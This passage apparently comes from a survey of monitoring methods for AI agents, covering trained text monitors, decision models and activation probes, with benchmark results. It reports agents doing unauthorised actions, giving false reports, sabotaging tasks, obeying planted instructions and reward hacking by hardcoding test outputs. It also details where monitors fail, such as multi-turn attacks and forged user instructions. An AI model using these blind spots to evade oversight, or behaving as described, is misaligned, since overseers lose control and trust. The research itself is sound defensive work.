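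Fewer examples might have been enough. In an earlier experiment, Ferrao and Kumar trained Qwen3.5-9B on soft targets from progressively larger parts of the training set. The model scored 0.699 with 204 trajectories, 0.811 with 996, and 0.823 with all 8,688. Each figure comes from one run, so the small differences mean little, but most of the improvement seems to come from the first thousand trajectories. AgentDoG 1.5 also improved greatly with about 1,000 examples.

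About 15% of the training trajectories still contain the agent's private reasoning, which Gleipnir is not supposed to see. Ferrao and Kumar noticed the mistake only after the teacher had scored everything. The test benchmarks contain no such reasoning, so if the mistake affected the test scores, it probably lowered them.

### Why soft targets helped only the small model

Training the 4B model on soft targets instead of hard labels raised its average score on the test benchmarks from 0.716 to 0.792. This is unlikely to be luck, because the worst of the three soft-target runs (0.777) beat the best of the three hard-label runs (0.746). The 27B model, with one run for each kind of target, scored 0.909 with soft targets and 0.904 with hard labels, which is no real difference.

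Ferrao and Kumar suggest that soft targets add less when the untrained model is already close to its teacher. The untrained 27B model scored 0.890 on the benchmarks and its teacher, Kimi K3, scored 0.908, so the teacher's uncertainty probably resembled the 27B model's own. The untrained 4B model scored 0.618 and had much more to learn from the soft targets. But there are only two models to compare, and the one closer to the teacher is also larger, so size could be the cause.

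*Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports a similar pattern for general multiple-choice decisions, as Ferrao and Kumar point out. Soft targets made no measurable difference to the paper's 31B model, but distillation from that model improved Qwen3.5-4B. This makes the pattern more credible but doesn't settle its cause, because the small model was again the weaker one.

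Hard labels were better for the 27B model on the validation set, at 0.966 against 0.922. That set closely resembles two of the five training collections, and the advantage disappeared on the other benchmarks. The 27B model may have learned peculiarities of those two collections from the hard labels, which would not help it monitor an unfamiliar agent.

### Results on six held-out benchmarks

The main test covers 6,395 trajectories from six benchmarks excluded from training. In AgentDojo, the agent encounters instructions planted in tool outputs. SHADE-Arena and CUA-SHADE-Arena contain sabotage and data theft, and the agents in CUA-SHADE-Arena operate a computer through its screen. In the other three, agents weaken the security of cloud infrastructure, sabotage machine-learning research, or tamper with the code that runs a model. The mean weights each benchmark equally, so the 148 research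 trajectories count as much as the 1,500 from AgentDojo.

The monitors had less information on the benchmarks than in training. In five of the six, the agent's messages are either missing or reduced to the names of its tool calls. On those five, a monitor had to rely mainly on tool calls and their results, and could not compare what the agent did with what it told the user.

The table gives the mean pAUROC@20, followed by recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

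| Base model | Untrained | Trained as a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.618, 38.6% | 0.770, 60.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.698, 50.3% | 0.821, 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.839, 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.890, 80.4% | 0.951, 87.4% |

The trained 9B model is an earlier Gleipnir release that was also trained on data about deception. The trained 4B model scores lower here than the 0.792 above because the released version runs in low precision, which reduces its score by about 0.03.

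The strongest reasoning monitor that Sinha and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.942, so the trained 27B model matches a frontier model that costs more than 200 times as much per check. These results don't show that Gleipnir is better, because the 95% interval around its score, 0.941 to 0.960, includes Claude's score, and the same monitor scored 0.935 in ordinary precision. Ferrao and Kumar also took Claude's score from the earlier work and cannot be certain that Claude read the same inputs. Sinha and colleagues did not report recall at 1%, so Gleipnir's 87.4% cannot be compared with Claude's recall.

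Gleipnir 27B also scored 0.042 higher than its teacher, Kimi K3. Nearly all of the difference comes from the SHADE-Arena task in which an agent books flights for conference visitors. In the attack runs, the agent typically buys 97% of the tickets from one airline that costs about twice as much as the others, compared with 9% in the harmless runs. Kimi K3 often rated the attack runs as no more suspicious than the harmless ones, which is defensible because the user had told the agent to book whatever flights it thought best and many of the travellers belonged to that airline's loyalty scheme. Without this task, Gleipnir scores 0.972 and Kimi K3 0.969.

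### What "specialised" means for a monitor

The untrained Qwen3.8-27B, a general model with a written instruction, beat the trained 4B model, which scored 0.770, by 0.120. Its newer release is not the main reason, since Qwen3.5-27B, from the same release as the 4B model, scored 0.839 without training, slightly above the trained 9B model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the trained 4B monitor missed 39% of the harmful trajectories, compared with 20% for the untrained Qwen3.8-27B.

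"Specialised" describes how developers prepared a monitor, and a specialised monitor can still do worse than a general model. Training helped at every size Ferrao and Kumar tried. It helped the 4B model more (0.152) than the 27B model (0.061), but not enough to make up for the difference in size. An operator who can afford to run a 27B model is therefore better off with it, even untrained, than with a trained 4B model. If the operator can afford only a 4B model, the improvement easily justifies the few hours of training.

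A larger monitor also seems to stay general enough after training to use a more detailed policy. Ferrao and Kumar trained both Gleipnir monitors with a 133-token instruction. When they instead gave the 27B monitor the teacher's full description of harmful behaviour, which it had never seen in training, its score rose from 0.909 to 0.935. The 4B monitor's score did not improve. The full description gave more detail about the same offences but did not add new kinds.

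Poorly chosen training can make a good model worse. Untrained, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.919 with an instruction and a decision token, but it scored only 0.841 after Sinha and colleagues trained it to write an analysis and a score. Training was not the only difference, since the trained version wrote a coarse rating and never received the description of scheming. Even so, an operator with a strong model should test it untrained before paying to specialise it.

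### Decision models

Some models give only one form of answer but can handle many subjects. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that takes a state (the material to judge), a question and a set of options, and returns a probability for each option from one forward pass. It writes no text. An operator can use one as a monitor by supplying the agent's trajectory as the state, asking whether it contains harmful behaviour, and offering yes and no as the options. The same model could handle an unrelated task, such as sorting invoices, in the next request.

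TypeSafe AI started the category in September 2026 with a model called Jev. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), describes Jev as a function that turns unstructured material into "typed probabilistic decisions" and says that it cannot hallucinate. This is true in the sense that Jev cannot return anything outside the options it was given, but it can still pick the wrong one. Jev's weights and training data are not public. By October, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a community index listed more than 170 decision models from many developers.

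Open decision models show that a general model needs little modification to become a decision model. If each option has a letter, the model's probabilities for A, B, C and so on as the next token already work as a decision, as the tokens 0 and 1 do for a prompted monitor. Geuter and colleagues copied the part of the model that produces these letters into a separate output layer, then trained that layer together with a LoRA adapter on 261,561 questions. The resulting model reached about the same average accuracy as Jev on seven public data sets. Another method is to let a model reason, record its answer, and train it to give that answer immediately.

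In an ordinary language model, the computation at each token can use only the tokens before it. Two other open models, Perplexity's Decider and Drex Max, drop this restriction in some of their layers, so they can use the agent's later actions when processing an early command. Drex's developers associate this change with higher accuracy, but they did not test the same model with and without it.

Ferrao and Kumar tested ten decision models on the same six benchmarks. They had found no published evaluation of such models on harmful behaviour in agent trajectories, so the comparison relies only on their work. The table lists five of the ten, with the Gleipnir monitors and an untrained general model for reference.

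| Monitor | pAUROC@20 | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 27B | 0.951 | 87.4% |
| Decider v1.2 | 0.896 | 75.9% |
| Decider v1.3 | 0.894 | 81.5% |
| d1-ultra | 0.893 | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.890 | 80.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.876 | 78.3% |
| Drex Max | 0.830 | 56.6% |
| Gleipnir 4B | 0.770 | 60.6% |

Decider v1.2 is the most informative of these, because Perplexity built it on Qwen3.8-27B, the base model of Gleipnir 27B. Decider's training on general decisions barely changed the base model's score, from 0.890 to 0.896, and slightly lowered recall. Gleipnir's training on agent trajectories raised the score to 0.951. The subject of the training therefore seems to help a monitor more than practice at answering in one step. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since Decider also reads in both directions and received a differently worded question.

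An operator with no training data can still get a good monitor, because several decision models work well without further training. Most of the ten beat Gleipnir 4B, and d1-ultra came within three percentage points of Gleipnir 27B in recall. The other models' scores vary widely, and the lowest, 0.674, belongs to d1, a smaller version of d1-ultra.

*General Decision Models* (2026) finds that these models usually pick the likeliest answer but assign it too high a probability. This does not affect pAUROC@20 if the order of the scores stays the same, because the metric depends only on that order. But an operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 cannot assume that nine in ten flagged trajectories will be harmful. *Commit or Abstain?* finds that the size of the error also varies with the wording of the question. Operators therefore have to set the threshold from the model's scores on known harmless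 trajectories, as they do with a prompted monitor.

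## Classifiers that read the agent's own activations

A probe calculates a score from the activations that the agent's model already produced while reading and writing the text. This takes very little extra computation, whereas even a small text monitor has to process the transcript again.

### From activations to a score

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe takes this list, h, from one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

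s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training sets w and b so that s is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. The agent's own weights do not change.

Since every token has its own h, developers need a way to get one score for a whole text. A mean probe averages the activations over all T tokens and scores the average:

s = σ(w·h̄ + b), where h̄ = (h_1 + … + h_T) / T

Cunningham and colleagues also tested a moving-average probe. It uses the weights of the mean probe but scores each token separately, giving s_t for token t. It then keeps a running average, starting from EMA_0 = 0:

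EMA_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 EMA_t−1

The final score is the highest value that EMA_t reaches anywhere in the text.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the weighted sum w·h + b is 3 for ten harmful tokens in a row and −3 for all the others. Each harmful token scores 0.95 on its own, and each harmless one scores 0.05. The mean probe averages the sums to −2.94, so the whole text scores 0.050, compared with 0.047 without the harmful passage. The moving average reaches 0.50 after one harmful token, 0.73 after two and 0.95 by the tenth.

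The moving average can also go wrong, because one harmless token with a stray high score is enough to push it to about 0.5. This is more likely in longer texts.

### How large a classifier a probe can match

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The probes read the activations of the largest of several models in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. For comparison, the researchers trained four smaller models from the family as separate classifiers. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised biology questions and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers.

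Two more methods reuse the main model's computation. A suffix probe appends a question asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then reads the activations at the last token. The other method retrains a copy of the model's last layer to answer such a question with "harmful" or "not". The chatbot keeps the original last layer and shares all the earlier layers with the classifier.

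The table compares each method with the separate classifiers, using log-scaled AUROC. Costs are shares of the main model's computation.

| Method | Own extra cost | Cost of a separate classifier that does about as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | below 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 25% |

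Cunningham and colleagues say the probe performed as well as a classifier about 2% of the main model's size. The overheads of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve performance.

The partly retrained models did no better than much smaller classifiers on data like their training set, but they did better on unfamiliar prompts. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the retrained models build on a larger model. So although developers train only a small part of the system when they use a probe or a retrained layer, that part still depends on the large model's computations.

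These results cover only prompts sent to a chatbot, not its answers or an agent's actions, and the models are now old. The smaller classifiers might also have done better with more training data, which would make the probes look less impressive.

Anthropic later tested probes on the chatbot's answers as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tried it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe beat a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost matched one built on Haiku 4.5 itself. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

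Part of the improvement came from a change in training. A conversation that turns harmful halfway through has one label, "harmful", although its first half may be innocent. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of innocent openings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore averages the weighted sums over 16 tokens to give z_t, and weights each position's loss by

e^z_t / (the sum of e^z over all positions)

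A position with z = 3 counts about 400 times as much in the loss as one with z = −3. The probe can therefore score the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no effect on the loss, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation dominates it.

Anthropic uses a probe of this kind with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the first of two stages.

### Long inputs to Gemini

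Agent transcripts are long, so how a probe combines its token scores matters a lot. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts, but for one test they hid harmful requests in large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

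| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with a 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean probe failed almost completely, as the example with 1,000 tokens suggests. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the harmful prompts but also flagged far too many harmless ones. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but there were so many tokens that the harmful ones still had too little effect on the result.

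Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues solved it with fewer resources by taking the weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeping the highest. The moving average puts half its weight on a single token, so a longer window probably protects better against stray scores.

Across all nine kinds of test prompt, the windowed probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Kramár and colleagues treat the two as comparable because the uncertainty is large. The probe was clearly worse at detecting attacks that developed over several turns, missing 26% of them while Gemini missed 14%. This could matter for agents, whose harmful plans often develop over many steps. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the experiments covered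 only what users sent to the model.

### Predicting an agent's unauthorised actions

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) used a linear probe that averages scores from five layers to predict whether an agent is about to take an action it has no permission for. They used a second readout to predict whether the agent will then give a false report. The agents were four open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b.

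Each task comes in two versions that differ in one fact. For example, a data export might be allowed in one version because someone has approved a ticket, and forbidden in the other because nobody has. The training data include the same action with and without permission, so the readout cannot succeed just by recognising risky kinds of action. The readout uses the agent's activations after the agent finishes reasoning but before it writes the tool call.

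The main comparison was with Qwen3.8-27B, prompted to act as a monitor. It read the agent's history and reasoning, then wrote out its own reasoning before giving a probability. Fayyazi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words in the transcript. The table gives the AUROC, calculated within each model and task type.

| What the monitor has to predict | Readout | Word classifier | Prompted monitor |
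|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action, just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Unauthorised action, just before the tool call | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| False report, just before the agent writes it | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.656 |
| The same, when told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

Just before the tool call, the readout and the prompted monitor perform almost equally well. The prompted monitor gave scores for only about a third of the cases, and on those it did better by 0.022. It was also better at telling an unauthorised action from the same action with permission (0.949 against 0.916). By this point the agent has usually written down its plan, so even the word classifier does well.

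The readout has a clearer advantage when the agent has been told to hide something. In that case it predicted false reports better than the prompted monitor did, but it was not better at catching the unauthorised actions themselves. Its early warning, at 0.580, is too weak to use alone.

Fayyazi and colleagues also used the readout to prevent unauthorised actions. They restarted runs just before such an action and checked every tool call from there. At the first alarm, the system altered the agent's activations and had the agent write the turn again. At later alarms, the system referred the tool call to an approver, a program that applied the task's permission rules. The share of runs with a violation fell from 70% to 9% for Gemma-4, from 41% to 7% for Qwen3.8, from 35% to 20% for Muse and from 78% to 60% for gpt-oss. Agents finished authorised tasks about as often as before.

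The alterations and the approver contributed to this result. In a separate single-turn test, alarms from the prompted monitor prevented about as many violations as alarms from the readout.

### A billion times less computation

The readout needs far less computation and time than the prompted monitor. It uses between 56,000 and 133,000 arithmetic operations per action, about a hundred-millionth of what the agent uses. The prompted monitor uses more than 100 trillion, roughly a billion times as many as the readout and 4 to 64 times as many as the agent's turn. Scoring an action with the readout took under a tenth of a second, even with an extra forward pass to obtain the activations, while a call to the monitor took 33 seconds.

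The text monitor in this comparison used most of its computation to write roughly 1,800 tokens per call, so a monitor that answers with one decision token would need much less. But even that monitor would need something like a hundred million times as much computation as the readout, based on the figures in *The Agent Knew*.

### Finding the harmful part of a run

The largest agent in these experiments is Beam-501B, a model from Reflection AI with 501 billion parameters. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for it to detect when users want help with cyberattacks and when the agent provides it. The probe has about 350,000 weights and a small memory that it updates at every token. They trained it on over a million passages from agent runs, each labelled by a language model.

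They compared it with Kimi K3, prompted with the same policy. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless runs.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful runs caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe is much better at finding the harmful part of a run, but only slightly better at recognising that a run contains harm. An operator who reviews whole runs afterwards would gain little accuracy from it at this threshold, while one who wants to interrupt the agent at the right moment would gain more. Most of the harmless passages it flagged were in harmful runs, and some of these looked mislabelled when the researchers read them.

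Labelling individual passages seems to make this precision possible. When Alfano and colleagues trained similar probes with one label per run, the probes were slightly better at recognising harmful runs but much worse at locating the harm.

The probe had an advantage over Kimi K3 because the probe's training data came from the same sources as the test. On short, isolated requests from another benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other prompted models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe checked every token.

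With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when the probe shared a graphics processor with the model, and by 0.6% when the probe had an extra one to itself.

### What a probe depends on

Companies that rent their agents usually cannot use probes, and companies that have the weights may still lack suitable tools. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), the usual research tools for reading activations cannot abort a request or guarantee how quickly a probe will run.

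An operator who has the weights but did not read the activations during the original run can run the saved transcript through the model again. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, found that an exact replay works almost as well as the live computation. Their monitors were small trained adapters, not linear probes, and predicted whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer. Adapters that read an altered copy of the transcript (reworded, reformatted or with an added system prompt) did worse, but the gap was at most 0.014 AUROC with the best of these alterations. Any second run, however, loses much of the compute saving that makes probes attractive.

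An operator who lacks the agent's weights could have an open model read the transcript and probe that model's activations instead. When Fayyazi and colleagues tried this, a probe on Qwen3.8 detected violations in gpt-oss's runs with an AUROC of 0.86, but reached only 0.59 on transcripts from closed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

A new agent also needs a new probe, because the weights in w fit one model's activations, but the labelled examples can be reused. Alfano and colleagues trained partly on transcripts from other models, which they ran through Beam to obtain its activations. Their probe has a fixed policy, so covering a new kind of misuse would require new labels and more training.

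The most awkward limit of a probe is that it relies on the internals of the model it judges. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that their readout detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised, so it is likely to be wrong when the agent is wrong. When attackers planted instructions signed with the user's name, the agents mistook them for real requests. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless actions, the readout flagged only 7% of gpt-oss's actions that followed such instructions. After the researchers retrained it on 29 tasks from the benchmark containing these attacks, it flagged 89%.

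Retraining did not always help. In simulated airline customer service, gpt-oss often broke rules it had never checked. The readout rarely raised an alarm, and violations were about as common with it as without it. A version retrained on similar decisions did no better, apparently because the activations held no sign that the action was forbidden. The same could happen with the deleted branches. If Claude Code believed that the user wanted the remote copies gone, a probe for knowing violations would probably not flag the command.

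## How monitors do outside the cases they were built for

Retraining a monitor for a new kind of harm requires examples of that harm, and an operator may have none until something has gone wrong. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) points out that a safety classifier can still fail in situations outside its training data. It adds that this is hard to measure with existing guard models, because their developers trained them on vast safety datasets. A tester therefore can't be sure that a case is new to the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a monitor themselves, so that they know exactly what its training data contains.

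### From cyber misuse to dangerous agents

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained general models (Qwen3 with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters) on one classification task and tested them on others. They trained the models only on the decision token, using hard labels. One training set contained about 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The main test used transcripts of agents that had either done a coding task faithfully or added a harmful side task.

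For comparison, they also trained a model directly on agent transcripts from two environments and tested it on two others. Training on cyber misuse alone produced 75% of the improvement from direct training. For example, if direct training raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.90, cyber training would raise it to 0.85. The cyber dataset was more than ten times larger than the set of agent transcripts, so an equal number of cyber examples might have helped less.

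Other training data helped less with agent transcripts. However, training on unrelated film reviews was surprisingly helpful on a different test, in which a model answers a biology question while secretly working on a mathematics problem. Before training, the monitor's scores on that test were badly calibrated, which seems to explain part of the gain.

An operator who has only a few agent transcripts can add cyber conversations to the training data. Qwen3-8B's performance was still rising at 14 cyber examples per agent transcript. The two kinds of example came with different questions, so the model did not simply become a detector of cyber misuse.

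The trained model also did as well as before when Martin and Roger reworded the question and changed the permitted answers from 0 and 1 to no and yes. When they trained it on cyber data with text meant to trick the classifier added to the users' messages, it also became more resistant to similar text in an agent's messages, although this depended on the learning rate.

Training on a single token improved monitors that reason before answering. After training on cyber misuse, Qwen3-8B's AUROC in thinking mode rose from 0.84 to 0.94, although the training data contained no reasoning. Further tests suggest two causes. Over eight attempts at the same transcript, a trained model detected the side task nearly every time, while the original did so only sporadically. The trained model also gave a higher score when it detected the task. With gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons, the gains in thinking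 mode were small and inconsistent.

An operator can adapt a monitor to a new setting without labels. The monitor first judges unlabelled transcripts in thinking mode, then learns to give the same verdicts in a single token, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, Martin and Roger's model came close to one trained on the true labels. The method probably needs a model that is already fairly good at the task, since a model with poor judgement would be trained on its own wrong verdicts.

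### When training overrides the prompt

In some tests, training made the models worse at answering the question in the prompt. Martin and Roger trained a model to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack. They then asked it the same question about conversations involving chemical weapons and misinformation. The correct answer was no, but training had made the model more likely to say yes. It was applying a wider rule than the prompt stated, roughly "flag anything harmful", an effect they call overflowing.

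In another test, they kept the cyber conversations but changed the question to "is the user French?" The untrained model answered correctly. The trained model still answered yes when a conversation contained the kinds of harm it had learned to flag, a failure they call sticking. Sticking did not occur with the agent transcripts, which look quite different from the cyber conversations. The risk therefore seems greatest when an operator asks a new question about material similar to the monitor's training data. For instance, a monitor trained to find sabotage in coding sessions might still flag sabotage when the operator asks whether the agent deleted anything the user had not named.

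Both failures make sense given what the loss rewards. The question never changed during training, so the model could get every answer right without using it. "Answer the question in the prompt" and "say yes to harm" led to the same outputs, so the data didn't favour the first rule over the second. A general benchmark may not reveal the problem. Qwen3-8B scored 0.854 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, before training on cyber misuse and 0.856 afterwards.

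General instruction training largely fixed both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The training data contain many different requests, and a model can't respond well to them without using the content of each one. This probably restores the link between the prompt and the answer, though Martin and Roger measured only the improvement, not what caused it.

The order of training matters because an instruction example has far more tokens to learn than an agent transcript. Martin and Roger had 3,000 transcripts to classify, each with one token to learn, and 200,000 instruction examples with about 4,000 tokens each. A shuffled batch of 64 contains about one transcript on average. Its single token is averaged with roughly 250,000 others, so it has almost no effect on the loss. If the transcripts come first, each one's token makes up one sixty-fourth of the batch's loss.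 The model learns the task and keeps most of the gain through the 800 million instruction tokens that follow. Multiplying the classification loss by 125 in mixed batches also worked.

### A case where training transferred badly

Yang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the insecure-code part of their own data. Its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to 0%, with false alarms on only 3% of harmless answers. But it then missed 86% of the coding cases in which an AI exploited a loophole in how its work would be graded, compared with 49% before training. Training on the full set of 153,581 examples still left the miss rate for loopholes at 70%. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

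Part of the disagreement with Martin and Roger may come from the choice of measure, because they mostly used AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold as a miss rate does. The model trained on all the data also raised fewer false alarms overall, so it may have become less likely to flag anything. By contrast, a model trained on misleading hints in question answering missed little in almost every category, but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless answers.

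The prompt may matter too. Martin and Roger gave a written definition with every task, whereas the plain prompt in Yang and colleagues' benchmark did not define misbehaviour. If the training used a similar prompt, the model had to infer the definition from the examples, and examples of insecure code don't show whether exploiting a loophole counts as misbehaviour.

### Judging the text or judging the action

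Prompted monitors have no training that could override their instructions, but those instructions can be too narrow. Pramod and colleagues tested this by comparing 17 monitor configurations, 14 that prompt a general model and three based on guard models, on about 6,200 trajectories covering two threats. In the first, a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In the second, a tool output contains a planted instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 trajectories and ignores in 947.

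Two of the prompts show the monitor the same conversation. The content prompt has it judge how malicious the tasks are when taken together, while the action prompt has it judge how harmful the agent's latest action is. With Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, the content prompt did slightly better on split requests, with an AUROC of 0.961 against 0.953. On planted instructions, its AUROC was 0.521, barely above chance, compared with 0.985 for the action prompt.

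The content prompt failed because the harmless trajectories also contain the planted instruction. The agent ignores it, but the text is just as malicious. A trajectory's score is the highest score of any of its messages, so once the monitor gives the tool output a 10, nothing the agent does afterwards can lower the result. This happened in 63% of the harmless trajectories. The action prompt scores only the agent's messages, so part of its advantage comes from which messages it scores and not from its wording. The check in Claude Code could not make this mistake because it never sees tool outputs.

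Nine of the other prompts came from earlier work on split requests. They show the monitor only the user's messages and the tool outputs, which is reasonable when the user is the attacker. On planted instructions, their AUROC with Gemma was between 0.50 and 0.59. Pramod and colleagues then changed the simplest of the nine to include the agent's messages and ask about its latest action. Its AUROC rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6-27B.

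A prompt can be over-specialised, much as a trained model can. The nine prompts make assumptions about who the attacker is, and four of them also include worked examples of split requests. With Gemma, those four were close to chance on planted instructions (AUROC 0.50 to 0.52). They also gave so many harmless trajectories the top score that no threshold kept false alarms within 10%, even on the threat they were written for. Heavy optimisation can also over-specialise a prompt, as the overfitting in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* showed. But once somebody has noticed the problem, a prompt is quicker to correct than a trained model.

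The action prompt can also flag agents that refuse to do harm. Pramod and colleagues copied the split-request trajectories and changed the copies so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, action-based prompts flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, because the monitor had already flagged earlier preparation. The content prompt usually flagged more than 80%, and most models gave the refusal itself a score of 8 or more out of 10. Apparently they treated the agent's explanation of its refusal as further evidence of the user's bad intent.

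Early flags also explain why the action prompt caught 94% of split requests but its first flag fell within the harm window in only 43%. The 43% figure uses the threshold that was most favourable on the test data; a threshold fixed in advance gave 21%. On planted instructions, where the harm comes immediately after the agent commits to it, 95% of first flags fell within the window.

All these results allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless trajectories, which is far too many for most live systems. With a limit of 2%, five of the six main results with Gemma had no usable threshold. Gemma also wrote the trajectories, including the tool outputs, so real ones may be harder or easier to judge. But the action prompt did better on planted instructions with all nine models that ran both prompts, so its advantage there does not depend on using Gemma as the monitor.

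### Guard models and size

The table compares guard models with general models of several sizes on the same benchmark. The Qwen3.5 models received the action prompt but no training as monitors. The last column gives recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| Monitor | Split requests, AUROC | Planted instructions, AUROC | Planted instructions, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B), own categories | 0.913 | 0.803 | 49% |
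| Llama Guard 4 (12B), benchmark's policy | 0.928 | 0.802 | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.897 | 0.634 | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.901 | 0.814 | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.942 | 0.919 | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.948 | 0.959 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.953 | 0.984 | 99.8% |

The guard models did reasonably well on split requests, where the harm is a kind their categories cover, such as fraud. They did much worse on planted instructions. None of their categories covers an agent that obeys someone other than its user, and replacing Llama Guard 4's categories with the benchmark's policy did not help. Pramod and colleagues also tested whether the transcript format was the problem, but changing it moved the AUROC by less than 0.02.

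Even so, these guards look far better than those in the AgentDoG tests, where Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4% of unsafe trajectories. One likely reason is that Pramod and colleagues scored trajectories by the probability of an "unsafe" verdict and set the threshold using harmless trajectories. A guard that almost never outputs "unsafe" can still assign that verdict a higher probability for harmful trajectories than for harmless ones. An operator who already runs a guard model should therefore try a new threshold before replacing it.

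On both threats, the general 4B model with a suitable prompt beat a guard model three times its size. Size mattered most for planted instructions, where recall rose from 46% with 2B parameters to nearly 100% with 27B. But using a larger model did not make up for using the wrong prompt. With the content prompt, the AUROC on planted instructions was 0.71 for the 2B model and about 0.6 for each larger model.

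### Reward hacking by other agents

The Gleipnir monitors were trained on agents with secret side tasks. Ferrao and Kumar also tested them on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is checked. For example, a coding agent might write the expected test outputs into its program instead of solving the problem. The test included 124 reward hacks and 1,823 legitimate runs from 15 agent models working on nine programming problems. Each monitor kept a threshold meant to flag 1% of the harmless runs in the six earlier benchmarks.

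| Monitor | All 124 hacks flagged | 69 hacks on one problem | 55 hacks on other problems | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 4B | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Gleipnir 27B | 28% | 3% | 60% | 1.1% |
| Decider v1.3 | 17% | 1% | 36% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 7% | 0% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 53% | 26% | 87% | 6.0% |

One problem accounts for most of the misses. It accepts any valid answer, but its visible test checks for one exact output. In the missed runs, the agents wrote a correct general solution and then added the expected output for the sample case, so their programs were still right for every input. In some legitimate runs on this problem, the agent edited the faulty test instead, which looks at least as suspicious. Whether such a run is a hack depends largely on the agent's intent, which is hard to judge from the tool calls alone.

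Giving the monitors the agents' messages did not help. In 23 of these hacks the agent had written messages, often stating openly that it was adding the sample output because the test required it. Gleipnir 4B's median score for these runs fell from 0.29 to 0.22 when it could read the messages. The monitor's instructions did not mention incorrect tests, so a frank explanation may have made the shortcut look more acceptable.

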